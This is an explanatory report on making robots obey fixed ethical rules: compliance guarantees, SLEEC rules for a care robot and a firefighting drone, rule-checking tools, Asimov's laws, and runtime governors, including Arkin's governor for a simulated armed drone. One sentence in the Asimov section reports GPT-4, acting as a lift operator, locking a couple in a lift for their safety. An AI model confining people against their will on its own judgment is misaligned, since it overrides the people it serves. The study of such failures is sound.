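# Making robots obey fixed ethical rules, and the harder problem of choosing the rules

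## What does it mean to guarantee that a robot obeys an ethical rule?

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make computer systems, including robots, act within the moral, legal and social norms of the people around them. Much of the work starts from ethical rules, which are statements, fixed before the robot acts, of what it must, may or must not do for moral, legal or social reasons. Engineers then look for a compliance guarantee, which is a justified claim that the robot will follow its rules, given stated assumptions about its program, sensors and surroundings. Deciding which rules the robot should have, and which take priority, is a separate task called rule selection. A robot can therefore obey its rules even if its designers chose them badly.

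### A fallen user who does not want help

The ALMI project (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) built a prototype home robot for a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The robot helps cook pasta and calls emergency support if the user falls. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives it a rule for falls. If the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during that time. The "unless" clause, known as a defeater, protects the user's autonomy by letting someone who has slipped but is unhurt stop the robot from calling.

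Suppose the engineers have programmed the robot to finish its current task before it turns to an emergency, and the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot carries on for a while, then abandons the errand, gets the user's assent and calls. The rule is sound, but the robot has broken it, because the call comes five ticks of the model's clock after the fall, past the four-minute limit.

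Now suppose the robot works as designed and the user is unconscious. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the defeater applies. Calinescu and colleagues point out that, under the rule as written, the robot never calls help for an unresponsive person on the floor. The fault lies in the rule, which the robot follows perfectly. Their revised version bans the call only when the person is responsive and withholds assent. It also cuts the ban to one minute, because the longer one could block a call about a fire. The robot now has to detect responsiveness, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

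Software tools can catch both faults. To find the late call, people must supply a tool with the rule and a model of the robot. To find the problem with the unresponsive user, they must also supply a statement of the robot's purpose, because the rule is too restrictive only in relation to that purpose. No tool can determine whether the robot should respect a refusal from a conscious but cognitively impaired person who has just fallen. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018), make the same distinction for the whole field. They ask how a system should behave and who decides this, and then, as an equally important problem, how to build the system so that it follows the chosen code.

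### Where a rule can act on a robot

A robot reaches an action in stages. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, splits the requirement to stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian into what the robot perceives, what it decides and how it executes the decision. In the care robot, perception software turns camera pixels and microphone sound into propositions such as "person on floor" or "user assents". Roboticists call these propositions beliefs, meaning only that the program stores them and acts on them. A decision program compares beliefs with goals and picks a plan, which lower layers turn into movement. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) illustrates a standard three-layer design with the goal "deliver package", the task "pick up object" and the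 motor action "move arm up".

Developers can add a rule at several points on this path. They can put it into the training data by labelling examples of falls with and without assent. They can apply it when the robot chooses among candidate plans, or place a governor, a separate checking component, between the chosen action and the motors. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of this sort for a humanoid robot that supports diabetic patients in rehabilitation. The program monitors the robot and its situation, determines which rules apply and adjusts the robot's behaviour to fit them, without changing the robot's own control logic.

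A robot can apply a rule only to the information its program receives. If the camera misses a fall, "person on floor" never becomes true in the program and the rule never fires. The log would then show that the robot complied, even though an injured person was lying nearby. Dennis and Slavkovik note that most work in machine ethics assumes, usually implicitly, that some other source gives the ethical reasoner complex and nuanced information about the situation.

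### Which machines have rules to obey

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorts machines into four classes. An ethical-impact agent has good or bad effects, intended or not; his example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, such as a cash machine designed to pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent identifies ethically relevant information in varied situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. A full ethical agent does this too, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does.

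Fixed rules concern mainly the implicit and explicit classes. The watch contains no ethical rule that it could break. A full agent could examine a rule and reject it, since *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) defines such agents by their capacity to decide their own criteria of right and wrong. In the cash machine and the explicit agent, a developer put the ethics there and can reasonably be asked to show that it works. Dennis and Slavkovik prefer implicit agents where they are sufficient, because developers can evaluate the moral choices while building the machine. They reserve explicit reasoning for settings too complex or unpredictable for that. The fall rule resembles a cash machine's withdrawal limit if it is compiled into the control program, but comes closer to explicit agency if a module weighs it against the rule about fires.

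Moor's classes don't specify how a machine gets its ethics. In top-down design, developers choose a set of rules or a moral theory in advance and program the system to apply it. In bottom-up design, the system learns from examples of better and worse conduct. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a program by Anderson and Anderson that learns from pairs of actions in which one is more ethical than the other. Whole numbers represent how much each action involves features such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy, and the program derives from the pairs a general principle for deciding which of two actions is preferable.

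Developers can inspect top-down rules and formally verify them before the robot leaves the laboratory. But the rules conflict with one another, and developers must write out in formal language whatever common sense the rules rely on. Learned behaviour may adapt better to situations nobody foresaw, but it is much harder to certify. Charisi and colleagues rightly doubt that learning spares engineers the choice of a moral theory, because somebody has to pick the features the system uses, and picking only consequences already favours one kind of moral theory. Hybrid designs, which start from rules and adjust them or learn some of the inputs to a fixed theory, have both sets of difficulties.

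### The parts of a guarantee

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is the one people need or want. Verification should find the care robot's late call, while the unresponsive user is a problem for validation. Asking the people affected to approve the rules is only part of validation. Dennis and Fisher argue from their own experience that people can approve a rule set without seeing what follows from it.

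Verification yields a guarantee, and every guarantee has three parts: a property, a model of the system, and assumptions that connect the model to the world. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the connection as a formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The condition on the left is that the model m and the material x that went into the design, such as training data, together satisfy Ĝ, the property as stated for the model. The other condition is that u, the whole combination of model, design material, real robot and real surroundings, satisfies the set of assumptions A. If both conditions hold, the real robot w in its real environment e satisfies G, the property that people care about.

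For the care robot, Ĝ is the fall rule and m is a diagram of the control program with a clock. A includes claims that the camera recognises a fall promptly, that the speech software does not mistake a groan for a refusal, and that the phone connection works. If any of these claims is false, the proof is still mathematically correct but no longer gives any reason to trust the robot.

Researchers often leave the assumptions behind a guarantee vague. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems, published between 2014 and 2024. Assumptions about the model were the most common. Authors frequently underspecified assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated any about neural networks. The survey left out research on interaction with people, so it does not directly cover care robots, whose guarantees depend heavily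 on what a person says and does.

A guarantee can also fail because the model is inaccurate. Dennis and Slavkovik report an attempt to calculate how likely a robot was to "rescue" a person heading for danger, using a model in which both moved on a five-by-five grid. The calculated probabilities differed greatly from those in experiments, largely because the modelled environment was so unlike the real one. Roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap. One response, which *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) credits to Mitsch and colleagues, is to use the verified model to derive monitors that check whether the world still matches the model as the robot runs.

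### Stronger and weaker assurance

People use "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. The table lists five kinds of assurance from strongest to weakest, with the fall rule as the example.

| Kind of assurance | What it supports | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof over all modelled cases | In every possible run of the model, the robot keeps the rule | Something real that the model omits |
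| Blocking at run time | The robot cannot carry out a call that the checker recognises as forbidden | A false belief about the user, or a fault in the checker |
| Statistical bound | With stated confidence, breaches are rarer than a given rate | Homes or users unlike those in the sample |
| Test results | The robot kept the rule in the falls that engineers tried | A fall that nobody tried |
| Instruction with no enforcement | The rule is among the robot's instructions | The robot misreads the rule or does not follow it |

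The ranking assumes that the supporting work is equally good in each row. A proof about a five-by-five grid may deserve less trust than a careful trial in a real kitchen, which is a reason to combine methods. For a robot that hands objects to a person, *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) combines formal analysis, simulated tests and experiments on the physical robot.

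Proof comes first because it covers situations before anyone meets them. It is usually done by model checking, an automatic search through every run of a model. Blocking actions has the advantage of working on the actual robot, and it suits prohibitions best. A duty to act is harder to enforce this way, because stopping one action does not identify the right one. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects weakening brakes but cannot by itself determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid certain conditions or stop altogether.

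Statistical bounds require a lot of testing when breaches are rare and serious. Leahy and colleagues also give a target of less than one accident per million hours. If accidents happen at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). A robot that only just missed the target would still have a 5% chance of having no accidents in about three million hours, or 340 years of continuous running for one robot. Engineers would have to field many unverified robots to collect that evidence, so they usually derive requirements for sensors, motors and software and check those instead.

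Test results cover only the cases tried. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gives harmful instructions to language models controlling a simulated attendant. It reports a typical measure, the violation rate, which is the share of responses that break at least one principle of medical ethics. Another language model judges the responses, and the authors checked 45 of its verdicts by hand. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, treats ASIMOV-Agentic, a test suite for Google DeepMind's robot models, as necessary but insufficient. A score under test conditions does not certify the whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

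### Asimov's three laws

The best-known rules for robots are the three laws Isaac Asimov set out in his 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human or, by doing nothing, letting one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

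Researchers widely regard Asimov's three laws as inadequate. Moor observes that the First Law might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, or lead a robot assistant to interfere with any plan that carried some risk. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites Wallach and Allen's example of life-saving surgery, where a robot forbidden to injure anyone could not make the first incision. It adds that Asimov wrote the laws as a literary device to expose the flaws of such a code. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a dialogue in which GPT-4 was given the laws and the role of a lift operator during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and decided to lock a couple in the lift for their safety.

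Researchers still use the laws as a convenient ethical code for tests because they are short, familiar and specific to robots, and because their strict order of priority gives a program a definite requirement to meet. *ABHBench* (2026), a set of dilemmas for language models, drops the order and scores each law separately to avoid the known conflicts between them. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) puts the laws into a prompt that asks a model to label answers as ethical, neutral or non-ethical.

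Dennis and Fisher describe the most careful use of such a guarantee. In their example, a person walks towards a hazard and a robot can step in at several points. A simulator predicts the outcome of each option, and a governor ranks the options by Asimov's three laws. The researchers checked every combination of rankings that the simulator could pass to the governor, for two and for three options. They showed that the governor chose an option that broke the Third Law only when every alternative broke the First or the Second. They state that this verified the program against Asimov's priorities but did not validate those priorities against what the people concerned would want.

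## How are ethical rules written so that a robot can act on them?

A robot can act on an ethical rule only if the rule specifies a situation the robot can detect and a response it can perform. "Respect the user's autonomy" specifies neither, so someone has to choose both. For the ALMI care robot, Calinescu and colleagues use the user's assent as a proxy for autonomy, and speech recognition supplies a true-or-false value named humanAssents. The rule for falls uses only that value, so a frightened user who says yes just to end the conversation counts as having assented.

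Rules in ordinary language also need to be made precise before a program can use them. Leahy and colleagues observe that conduct people find obviously reasonable is very hard to state as requirements. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) work through a rule for a nursing-home robot, of the kind that lawyers, ethicists and engineers draft together. The robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. If the user is undressed, it leaves them closed and tells the user why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. The first "tells" means asks and the second means informs, so the two need different symbols. The robot has to sense whether the user has asked, is dressed and is distressed. The rule then determines whether it should open the curtains, keep them closed or speak.

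### Duties, exceptions and broken duties

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. If p stands for "the robot opens the curtains", O p means that the robot must open them, P p that it may, and F p that it must not. Logicians usually take O as basic and define P p as ¬O¬p (the robot has no duty to refrain) and F p as O¬p. The standard system also assumes that O p implies P p, which rules out contradictory duties.

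The notation separates statements that are easy to confuse in English. The formula ¬O p leaves the robot free to open the curtains or not, while O¬p requires it to keep them closed. *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) makes the same distinction in a rule about windows by using a separate symbol for the duty not to open a window.

Exceptions cause trouble because ordinary logic never withdraws a conclusion. If the robot must open the curtains whenever the user asks, and the user asks, then the robot must open them, and learning that the user is undressed changes nothing. Logics of defeasible reasoning let new information cancel a conclusion. Troquard and colleagues take a simpler route and write every exception into the conditions. Let a, d and h mean that the user asks, is dressed and is highly distressed, and let o, n and s be the duties to open the curtains, not to open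 them and to say why. The rule becomes:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Standard software can work out the robot's duties from this formula if it is given a value for each condition. In the versions written for Prolog and Answer Set Programming, two logic-programming systems, a missing fact counts as false. If the distress detector fails and reports nothing, the program treats an undressed user as calm and keeps the curtains closed.

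Some duties arise only because the robot has broken another one. Logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, describe a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm within two seconds if it starts filming near a person, and otherwise fly home. Another rule bars it from flying home for five minutes after the alarm, because its operators may be standing there. Write a for sounding the alarm and g for going home, ignore the timing, and suppose the loudspeaker is broken:

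- O a
- O(a → ¬g)
- ¬a → O g
- ¬a

The duty to sound the alarm, combined with the conditional below it, yields O¬g, which means the drone must not go home. But because the loudspeaker is broken, the rules also yield O g, which means the drone must go home. The instructions lead to this contradiction even though they make sense. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963, and many of the solutions proposed since then attach times to duties.

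### The SLEEC language

The drone's rules are written in SLEEC, a language with built-in support for times. The name stands for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns it covers. Getir Yaman and colleagues designed the syntax with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who preferred "unless" to the programmer's "if-then-else" because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

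A specification first declares what the robot can sense and do. An event, such as a smoke alarm or an emergency call, happens at an instant. A measure is a value the robot can look up whenever it needs to, such as the room temperature. Some measures conceal a lot of guesswork: the designers suggest inferring distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. Event names begin with a capital letter and measure names do not. A rule then has the form

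`when Event and condition then Response within time`

The condition is optional. The time limit is also optional, except in a prohibition, because a prohibition without one would disable the action permanently. An "otherwise" clause adds a fallback for a missed deadline, and an "unless" clause adds a defeater, which is a circumstance that overrides the rule.

In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) define what such a rule means using traces, which are timed records of events and measure values. Suppose the trigger occurs at time i and the condition is true. The robot satisfies "Response within t" if the response occurs between times i and i + t, inclusive. It satisfies "not Response within t" if the response does not occur during that period. A trace complies with the rule if the robot does what the rule requires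 every time the trigger occurs and the condition is true.

These definitions have consequences that are not obvious from the English wording. The robot checks the condition when the trigger occurs, so if a user refuses help when she falls and changes her mind twenty seconds later, the robot is still forbidden to call. A defeater with no response of its own cancels the duty without replacing it. For example, one rule in Feng and colleagues requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is underdressed. Taken alone, the rule does not stop the robot from opening them when the user is underdressed. Readers expect it to because, as Troquard and colleagues explain, "unless" suggests a prohibition in conversation, although a speaker can then cancel that suggestion without contradicting herself.

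An "otherwise" clause has a similar problem, because a robot that misses its deadline still complies with the rule if it then performs the fallback. A drone that never sounded its alarm and always flew home would pass every check, even though its designers meant flying home to be second best.

### Chains of defeaters

Published versions of the language disagree about rules with more than one defeater. The drone has such a rule:

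`when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35`

The idea is that sounding an alarm close to a person, probably a firefighter, is antisocial. Heat above 35 °C suggests a nearby fire, and that outweighs any concern about filming a bystander.

Feng and colleagues group the clauses from the left, as ((A unless B) unless C). The last defeater ("unless" condition) that is true decides what the rule requires, and if that defeater has no response, the rule requires nothing. Calinescu and colleagues give the same account. Troquard and colleagues, followed by Mirani and colleagues, instead nest each defeater inside the one before it, so a later defeater counts only when all the earlier ones hold.

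| Person nearby? | Above 35 °C? | If the last true defeater decides | If a later defeater needs the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound alarm | Sound alarm |
| Yes | No | Go home | Go home |
| Yes | Yes | No duty | No duty |
| No | Yes | No duty | Sound alarm |

The two readings give different results when it is hot and nobody is near. The drone's designers explain that no response is needed above 35 °C, which fits the left-hand reading. The difference is easy to miss in the curtain rule, because the curtains open under either reading when the user is dressed and distressed. The language allows curly brackets to make the grouping explicit, and it would be wise to use them when moving rules from one tool to another.

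Interpretations also differ when a rule sets no time limit for a response. Feng and colleagues treat the response as due at the same instant as the trigger. Getir Yaman and colleagues present a two-second limit as making a rule more specific, which suggests that the robot had longer without it.

### A smoke alarm after a fall

Two of the ALMI robot's rules show how timing can bring reasonable requirements into conflict. The fire rule is `when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`. The fall rule also requires a call, but its defeater is `unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`, which bans the call for four minutes if the person does not assent. Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as three minutes when they discuss the conflict, but this report uses the four minutes in the formal rule. Either ban can outlast the two-minute deadline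 for the fire call.

Suppose the user falls at time 0 and refuses help. The ban lasts until time B. The smoke alarm sounds at time s, in minutes after the fall, so the robot must call between s and s + 2. It can keep both rules only if part of that period lies after the ban. They conflict when

s + 2 ≤ B

With B = 4, the robot cannot keep both rules if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall. If the alarm sounds after one minute, the robot must call by minute three but may not call until minute four has passed. With B = 3, the rules conflict only if the alarm sounds in the first minute. Calinescu and colleagues say the rules conflict whenever the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, which is too broad for either value of B. With B = 4, an alarm at two and a half minutes still leaves the robot half a minute to call after the ban ends.

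Their repair cuts the ban to one minute. This works when the alarm sounds at or after the fall, because the inequality then fails. Any ban shorter than two minutes would work in those cases, and one minute is the longest such ban on a clock that counts whole minutes.

The repair does not cover an alarm that sounds before the fall, because the inequality also applies to negative values of s as long as the robot has not yet called. If the alarm sounds, the robot delays, and ninety seconds later the user falls, is responsive and refuses help, then the fire call is due in thirty seconds but the ban lasts sixty. The robot could avoid this by always calling at once, but the fire rule allows it to wait. This is still a conflict under Feng and colleagues' definition, because the robot has broken no rule before the fall and cannot avoid breaking one afterwards.

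Even a robot that acts promptly can face conflicting rules if its fall detector reports the same person more than once. Each report triggers the rule again and, if the user still refuses, starts a new one-minute ban on calls. Reports at zero, one and two minutes therefore block all calls for three minutes. If an alarm goes off half a minute after the fall, the robot must call by two and a half minutes, while the ban is still in force.

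Calinescu and colleagues also describe a safeguard in the running robot that lifts the ban when a smoke alarm sounds. Their written rules do not include this priority, so a robot with the safeguard could break the revised fall rule as written. Adding "and there is no smoke alarm" to the defeater would not fix the four-minute version, because the robot checks that condition at the time of the fall, before the alarm has sounded. The added condition works with the one-minute ban if it checks whether the robot still has to make a call about an alarm. New reports of a fall then start no ban while a fire call is outstanding, and a ban already running ends within a minute of the alarm, which leaves the robot at least another minute to call.

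Conflicts of this kind also arise outside ALMI. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a rule set in which one rule requires sending a message to a caregiver to prevent harm, but another forbids it out of respect for the user's autonomy and privacy.

### What the checking tools detect

Few people would find all these cases by reading the rules, so researchers have built software to search for them. SLEEC-TK translates each rule into tock-CSP, a notation for interacting processes in which an event called "tock" marks one unit of time passing. A model checker then compares the rules two at a time. It reports a conflict if no robot could always obey both, and a redundancy if obeying one always means obeying the other. Getir Yaman and colleagues tried this on the firefighting drone and on a robot that helps people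 dress. The checker reports a fault as a sequence of events. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) say in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* that non-technical readers find these sequences hard to interpret, and they use a language model to help explain them.

LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool built by Feng and colleagues, examines the whole rule set at once. Users can also specify what the robot should never do (concerns) and what it must remain able to do (purposes).

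| Fault | What the tool establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | After some possible history, no continuation keeps every rule | A smoke alarm one minute after a fall, under the four-minute ban |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule permits no new behaviour | A 30-minute limit for opening curtains, when other rules already require it within 20 |
| Insufficiency | The robot can keep every rule and still do something listed as a concern | The robot opens the curtains on an underdressed user |
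| Over-restrictiveness | The robot cannot keep every rule and achieve a listed purpose | The robot should stay with a fallen user for 30 minutes, but must call support within 10 and leave within 15 of calling |

The tool turns the rules into formulas of first-order logic and has a solver search for a trace that fits them. To test whether a rule is redundant, it looks for a trace that breaks this rule but keeps all the others. If none exists, the rule is redundant, and the solver's proof shows which clauses make it so. Conflicts are harder to detect, because the tool must find a trace that cannot be continued without breaking a rule. As a shortcut, it looks for moments when a duty arises but another unavoidable duty already blocks it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this misses some "transitive" conflicts, which arise only through duties triggered later, so a clean result does not prove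 that the rules are free of conflicts. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) puts the checks for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness last, because unresolved conflicts can distort their results.

The main evaluation covered 233 rules from nine projects, including ALMI, a driver-monitoring system and a drone that treats diseased trees. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules in small teams and reviewed them by hand. LEGOS-SLEEC then found 20 conflicts they had missed, including three among ALMI's 39 rules, taking less than a minute per project. Each conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures, which helps explain why the teams overlooked them. The tool also found eight redundancies and two cases of over-restrictiveness. The teams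 accepted 38 of its reports of insufficiency as genuine and dismissed six. They fixed most faults by adding a rule.

Those counts add up to 68 genuine faults, but the paper's abstract gives 62. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 for what appear to be the same 233 rules. The rule writers were also co-authors of the study, although they worked separately from the people who developed the method. The evaluation is good evidence that manual review misses conflicts, but weaker evidence of how many faults such rule sets usually contain. Kolyakov and colleagues later gave four practitioners an old and an improved version of the tool. All four resolved faults faster with the improved version, but each used the two versions on different projects.

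The tools that check the rules can also have faults. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) reports that researchers who re-encoded SLEEC rules for a different solver found several errors in the original logical translation, and the translation's developers had to correct them.

Mirani and colleagues add a test for realisability, which checks whether some robot could follow the rules whatever happened around it. In their example, a robot must never open a window in freezing weather and must open it when a dressed user asks. The rules are logically consistent, since a robot can follow both on a warm day, but they are not realisable, because no robot can follow both if a dressed user asks on a freezing day. The researchers solve this by making the duty to open the window depend on the temperature.

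### Ranking the rules

Designers can also decide in advance which rules should give way when they clash. Asimov's three laws are ranked in a strict order. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed a more flexible version for automated driving, called a rulebook. Each rule in a rulebook gives a possible path of the car a score of zero or more for how badly the path breaks it. The designers rank the rules, but they may rank some equally or leave them unranked relative to each other. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.

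When rules are strictly ranked, the smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car whose rules, in order of rank, are to avoid hitting people, to stay in lane and to brake gently. The car will cross the lane marking by 50 centimetres if staying in lane means hitting the pedestrian. If it can also miss the pedestrian by crossing only 40 centimetres and braking violently, it will do that instead. If the designers don't rank the lane rule and the braking rule relative to each other, the rules no longer determine which of those two paths is better, and the car needs another way to choose.

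If the ALMI robot's fire rule ranked above the ban, the robot would not need to calculate overlapping times and would call as soon as the alarm sounded. But the robot helps its user cook pasta, and a pan left on the stove could set off the alarm. A strict ranking would then override a conscious user's refusal because of burnt food. A defeater can account for such circumstances if somebody has thought of them and the robot can detect them.

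Ranking the rules also changes what engineers can guarantee. They try to show that a robot with a SLEEC rule set keeps every rule, but for a robot with a rulebook they can show only that it never accepts a worse breach of a higher-ranked rule for the sake of a lower-ranked one. A robot that follows its rulebook perfectly may therefore still break several of its rules.

### What consistency cannot show

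A checker treats the names in a rule only as labels, so it would find no conflict or redundancy in a rule set whose single rule forbade the robot to call for help for an hour after any fall. Tests for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness go further, but they compare the rules only with the concerns and purposes that people have listed. During the evaluation of LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool could establish that the rules allowed patients to disconnect the sensors that tracked their health, but the participants had to discuss whether this was bad. Calinescu and colleagues note that it is difficult to decide when a set of rules and defeaters is sufficient, and call for formal criteria for when to stop.

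Consistency also doesn't determine which of two repairs is better. Cutting the ALMI robot's ban from four minutes to one removes the conflict for every alarm that follows a fall, but so does leaving the ban as it is and giving the robot five minutes to report a fire.

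## How can a governor stop violations while the robot runs?

A rule set that passes every check still needs a program to apply it to the robot's behaviour. A governor does this by runtime enforcement, intervening when the robot is about to break a rule. Runtime verification only detects breaches. If the ALMI care robot began an emergency call against the user's wishes, a verification monitor would record the breach, whereas an enforcer would stop the call.

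A governor can be much simpler than the controller it supervises, because it only has to assess what the robot is about to do, not how the controller chose it. Engineers have built governors in very different ways, and the differences matter most when every available action is bad.

### Arkin's governor for armed drones

In 2009, Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built an ethical governor for a simulated armed drone, with funding from the US Army. Arkin hypothesized that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more humanely than human soldiers. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner compare the program to James Watt's mechanical governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe bounds. The ethical governor sits between the drone's controller and its actuators and checks every lethal action the controller proposes.

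Let ρ be the proposed action and U the set of all unethical lethal actions. In simplified notation, the governor G works as follows:

- G(ρ) = ρ if ρ is not in U
- G(ρ) = ø, or an acceptable alternative, if ρ is in U

The symbol ø means no lethal action. In the prototype, the drone resumes its mission without firing. The governor also reports which rule blocked the attack, so the planning software or a human commander can choose another course.

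Nobody could list every member of U, so the prototype stores general constraints and tests each action against them. A constraint is a record with several fields. They include its type (prohibition or obligation), its legal origin, a description for human readers, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical formula. The record that protects cultural property has this formula:

`TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`

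"Discriminated" means the drone has identified the target with enough certainty. The prototype keeps the laws of war in a long-term database because they rarely change. A short-term database holds the rules of engagement, the orders on the use of force for a particular mission. Prohibitions come from both sources, but obligations to attack come only from the rules of engagement.

In each cycle, the governor turns sensor data, mission information and the proposed action into statements such as "target within kill zone". If the drone has authority to use lethal force, the attack has a military purpose and a human has accepted responsibility, the governor then asks four questions:

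1. Has the drone identified the target with enough certainty?
2. Are all the active prohibitions false? A single true one blocks the attack.
3. Is at least one obligation true?
4. Can the drone attack without disproportionate harm to civilians?

If the answer to any question is "no," the drone does not fire. Because of the third question, it holds fire even when the laws of war would allow an attack, unless its orders require one.

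### Weighing the expected damage

To answer the fourth question, the governor searches for an acceptable way to carry out the attack. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and checks each position from which the drone could release it. It rejects any position that would break a prohibition, for instance because the blast would reach a hospital. For the remaining positions, it estimates casualties and damage to buildings and keeps the one with the lowest total.

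A table then sets the most collateral damage the drone may cause, given the target's military importance on a scale from 1 to 5. The limit is no damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. If the damage from the best position would exceed the limit, the program tries the next most effective weapon. If no weapon meets the limit, the drone holds fire.

The researchers invented this table's values for the demonstration, but any real version would need such a table, and it would contain the hardest moral judgement in the system. A drone attacking a level-5 target could cause high collateral damage without breaking any of its rules.

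The search could also protect civilians better. It stops at the first weapon whose damage is within the limit and minimises the damage from that weapon, without checking whether a smaller one would cause less.

### What the prototype demonstrated

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, a robot simulator. They set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its designated kill zone, and the controller ordered an attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so a prohibition applied and the governor blocked the attack.

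In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The target had an importance of 2, which allowed only low collateral damage. The governor rejected positions from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged either building, and found one that spared both but could kill the people in the taxi. The drone also carried Hellfire missiles. According to the prototype's hypothetical figures, the bomb endangered civilians within 2,000 feet and a missile only within 20, although the missile was much less likely to destroy the convoy. Because the bomb met the limit, the program did not need to evaluate the missile.

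These runs show that the governor could apply its constraints to situations its designers had prepared. They are weak evidence about real combat, because the design assumes the drone can reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that machines could not yet do this in most situations, though they expected machines to eventually do it better than humans.

The group also designed a component for cases in which the damage estimate proves wrong. After each attack, this "ethical adaptor" compares the actual damage with the estimate. If the damage was much worse, the adaptor increases a variable called guilt, a name that the researchers say implies no feeling in the robot. The increase is

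a(β − θ)

Here β is a weighted total of the casualties and excess damage, θ is a threshold set for the robot, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that can be lower for more important missions. As guilt rises, the adaptor switches off the drone's weapons, starting with the most destructive. If guilt exceeds a maximum, the adaptor disables all the weapons until people have reviewed the mission. Guilt cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

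The adaptor can limit repeated harm, but it acts only after an attack has gone wrong. Its settings also contain moral judgements. Setting a to 0.2 instead of 1 makes the same deaths add only a fifth as much guilt. Arkin and colleagues say they chose the weights for the different kinds of harm arbitrarily.

### A robot that simulates the consequences

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) class Arkin's work as simulation. They knew of only two projects that had given physical robots even limited moral principles, the Andersons' and Winfield's own. For the second project, Winfield, Blum and Liu designed a governor they call a consequence engine (*Towards an Ethical Robot*, 2014). It contains a simulator of the robot and its surroundings. While the main controller runs, the engine simulates each action the robot could take next, scores the results and passes the scores to the part of the controller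 that selects actions.

In the example used to explain the scoring, a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole. A score of 0 means safe and 10 means fatal.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
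| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

Under the ethical rule, if the person's score is the same for every action, the robot chooses whatever is safest for itself. If the scores differ, it chooses the action with the lowest score for the person. In the example, it moves ahead and to the right because a slow collision is better for the person than a fall.

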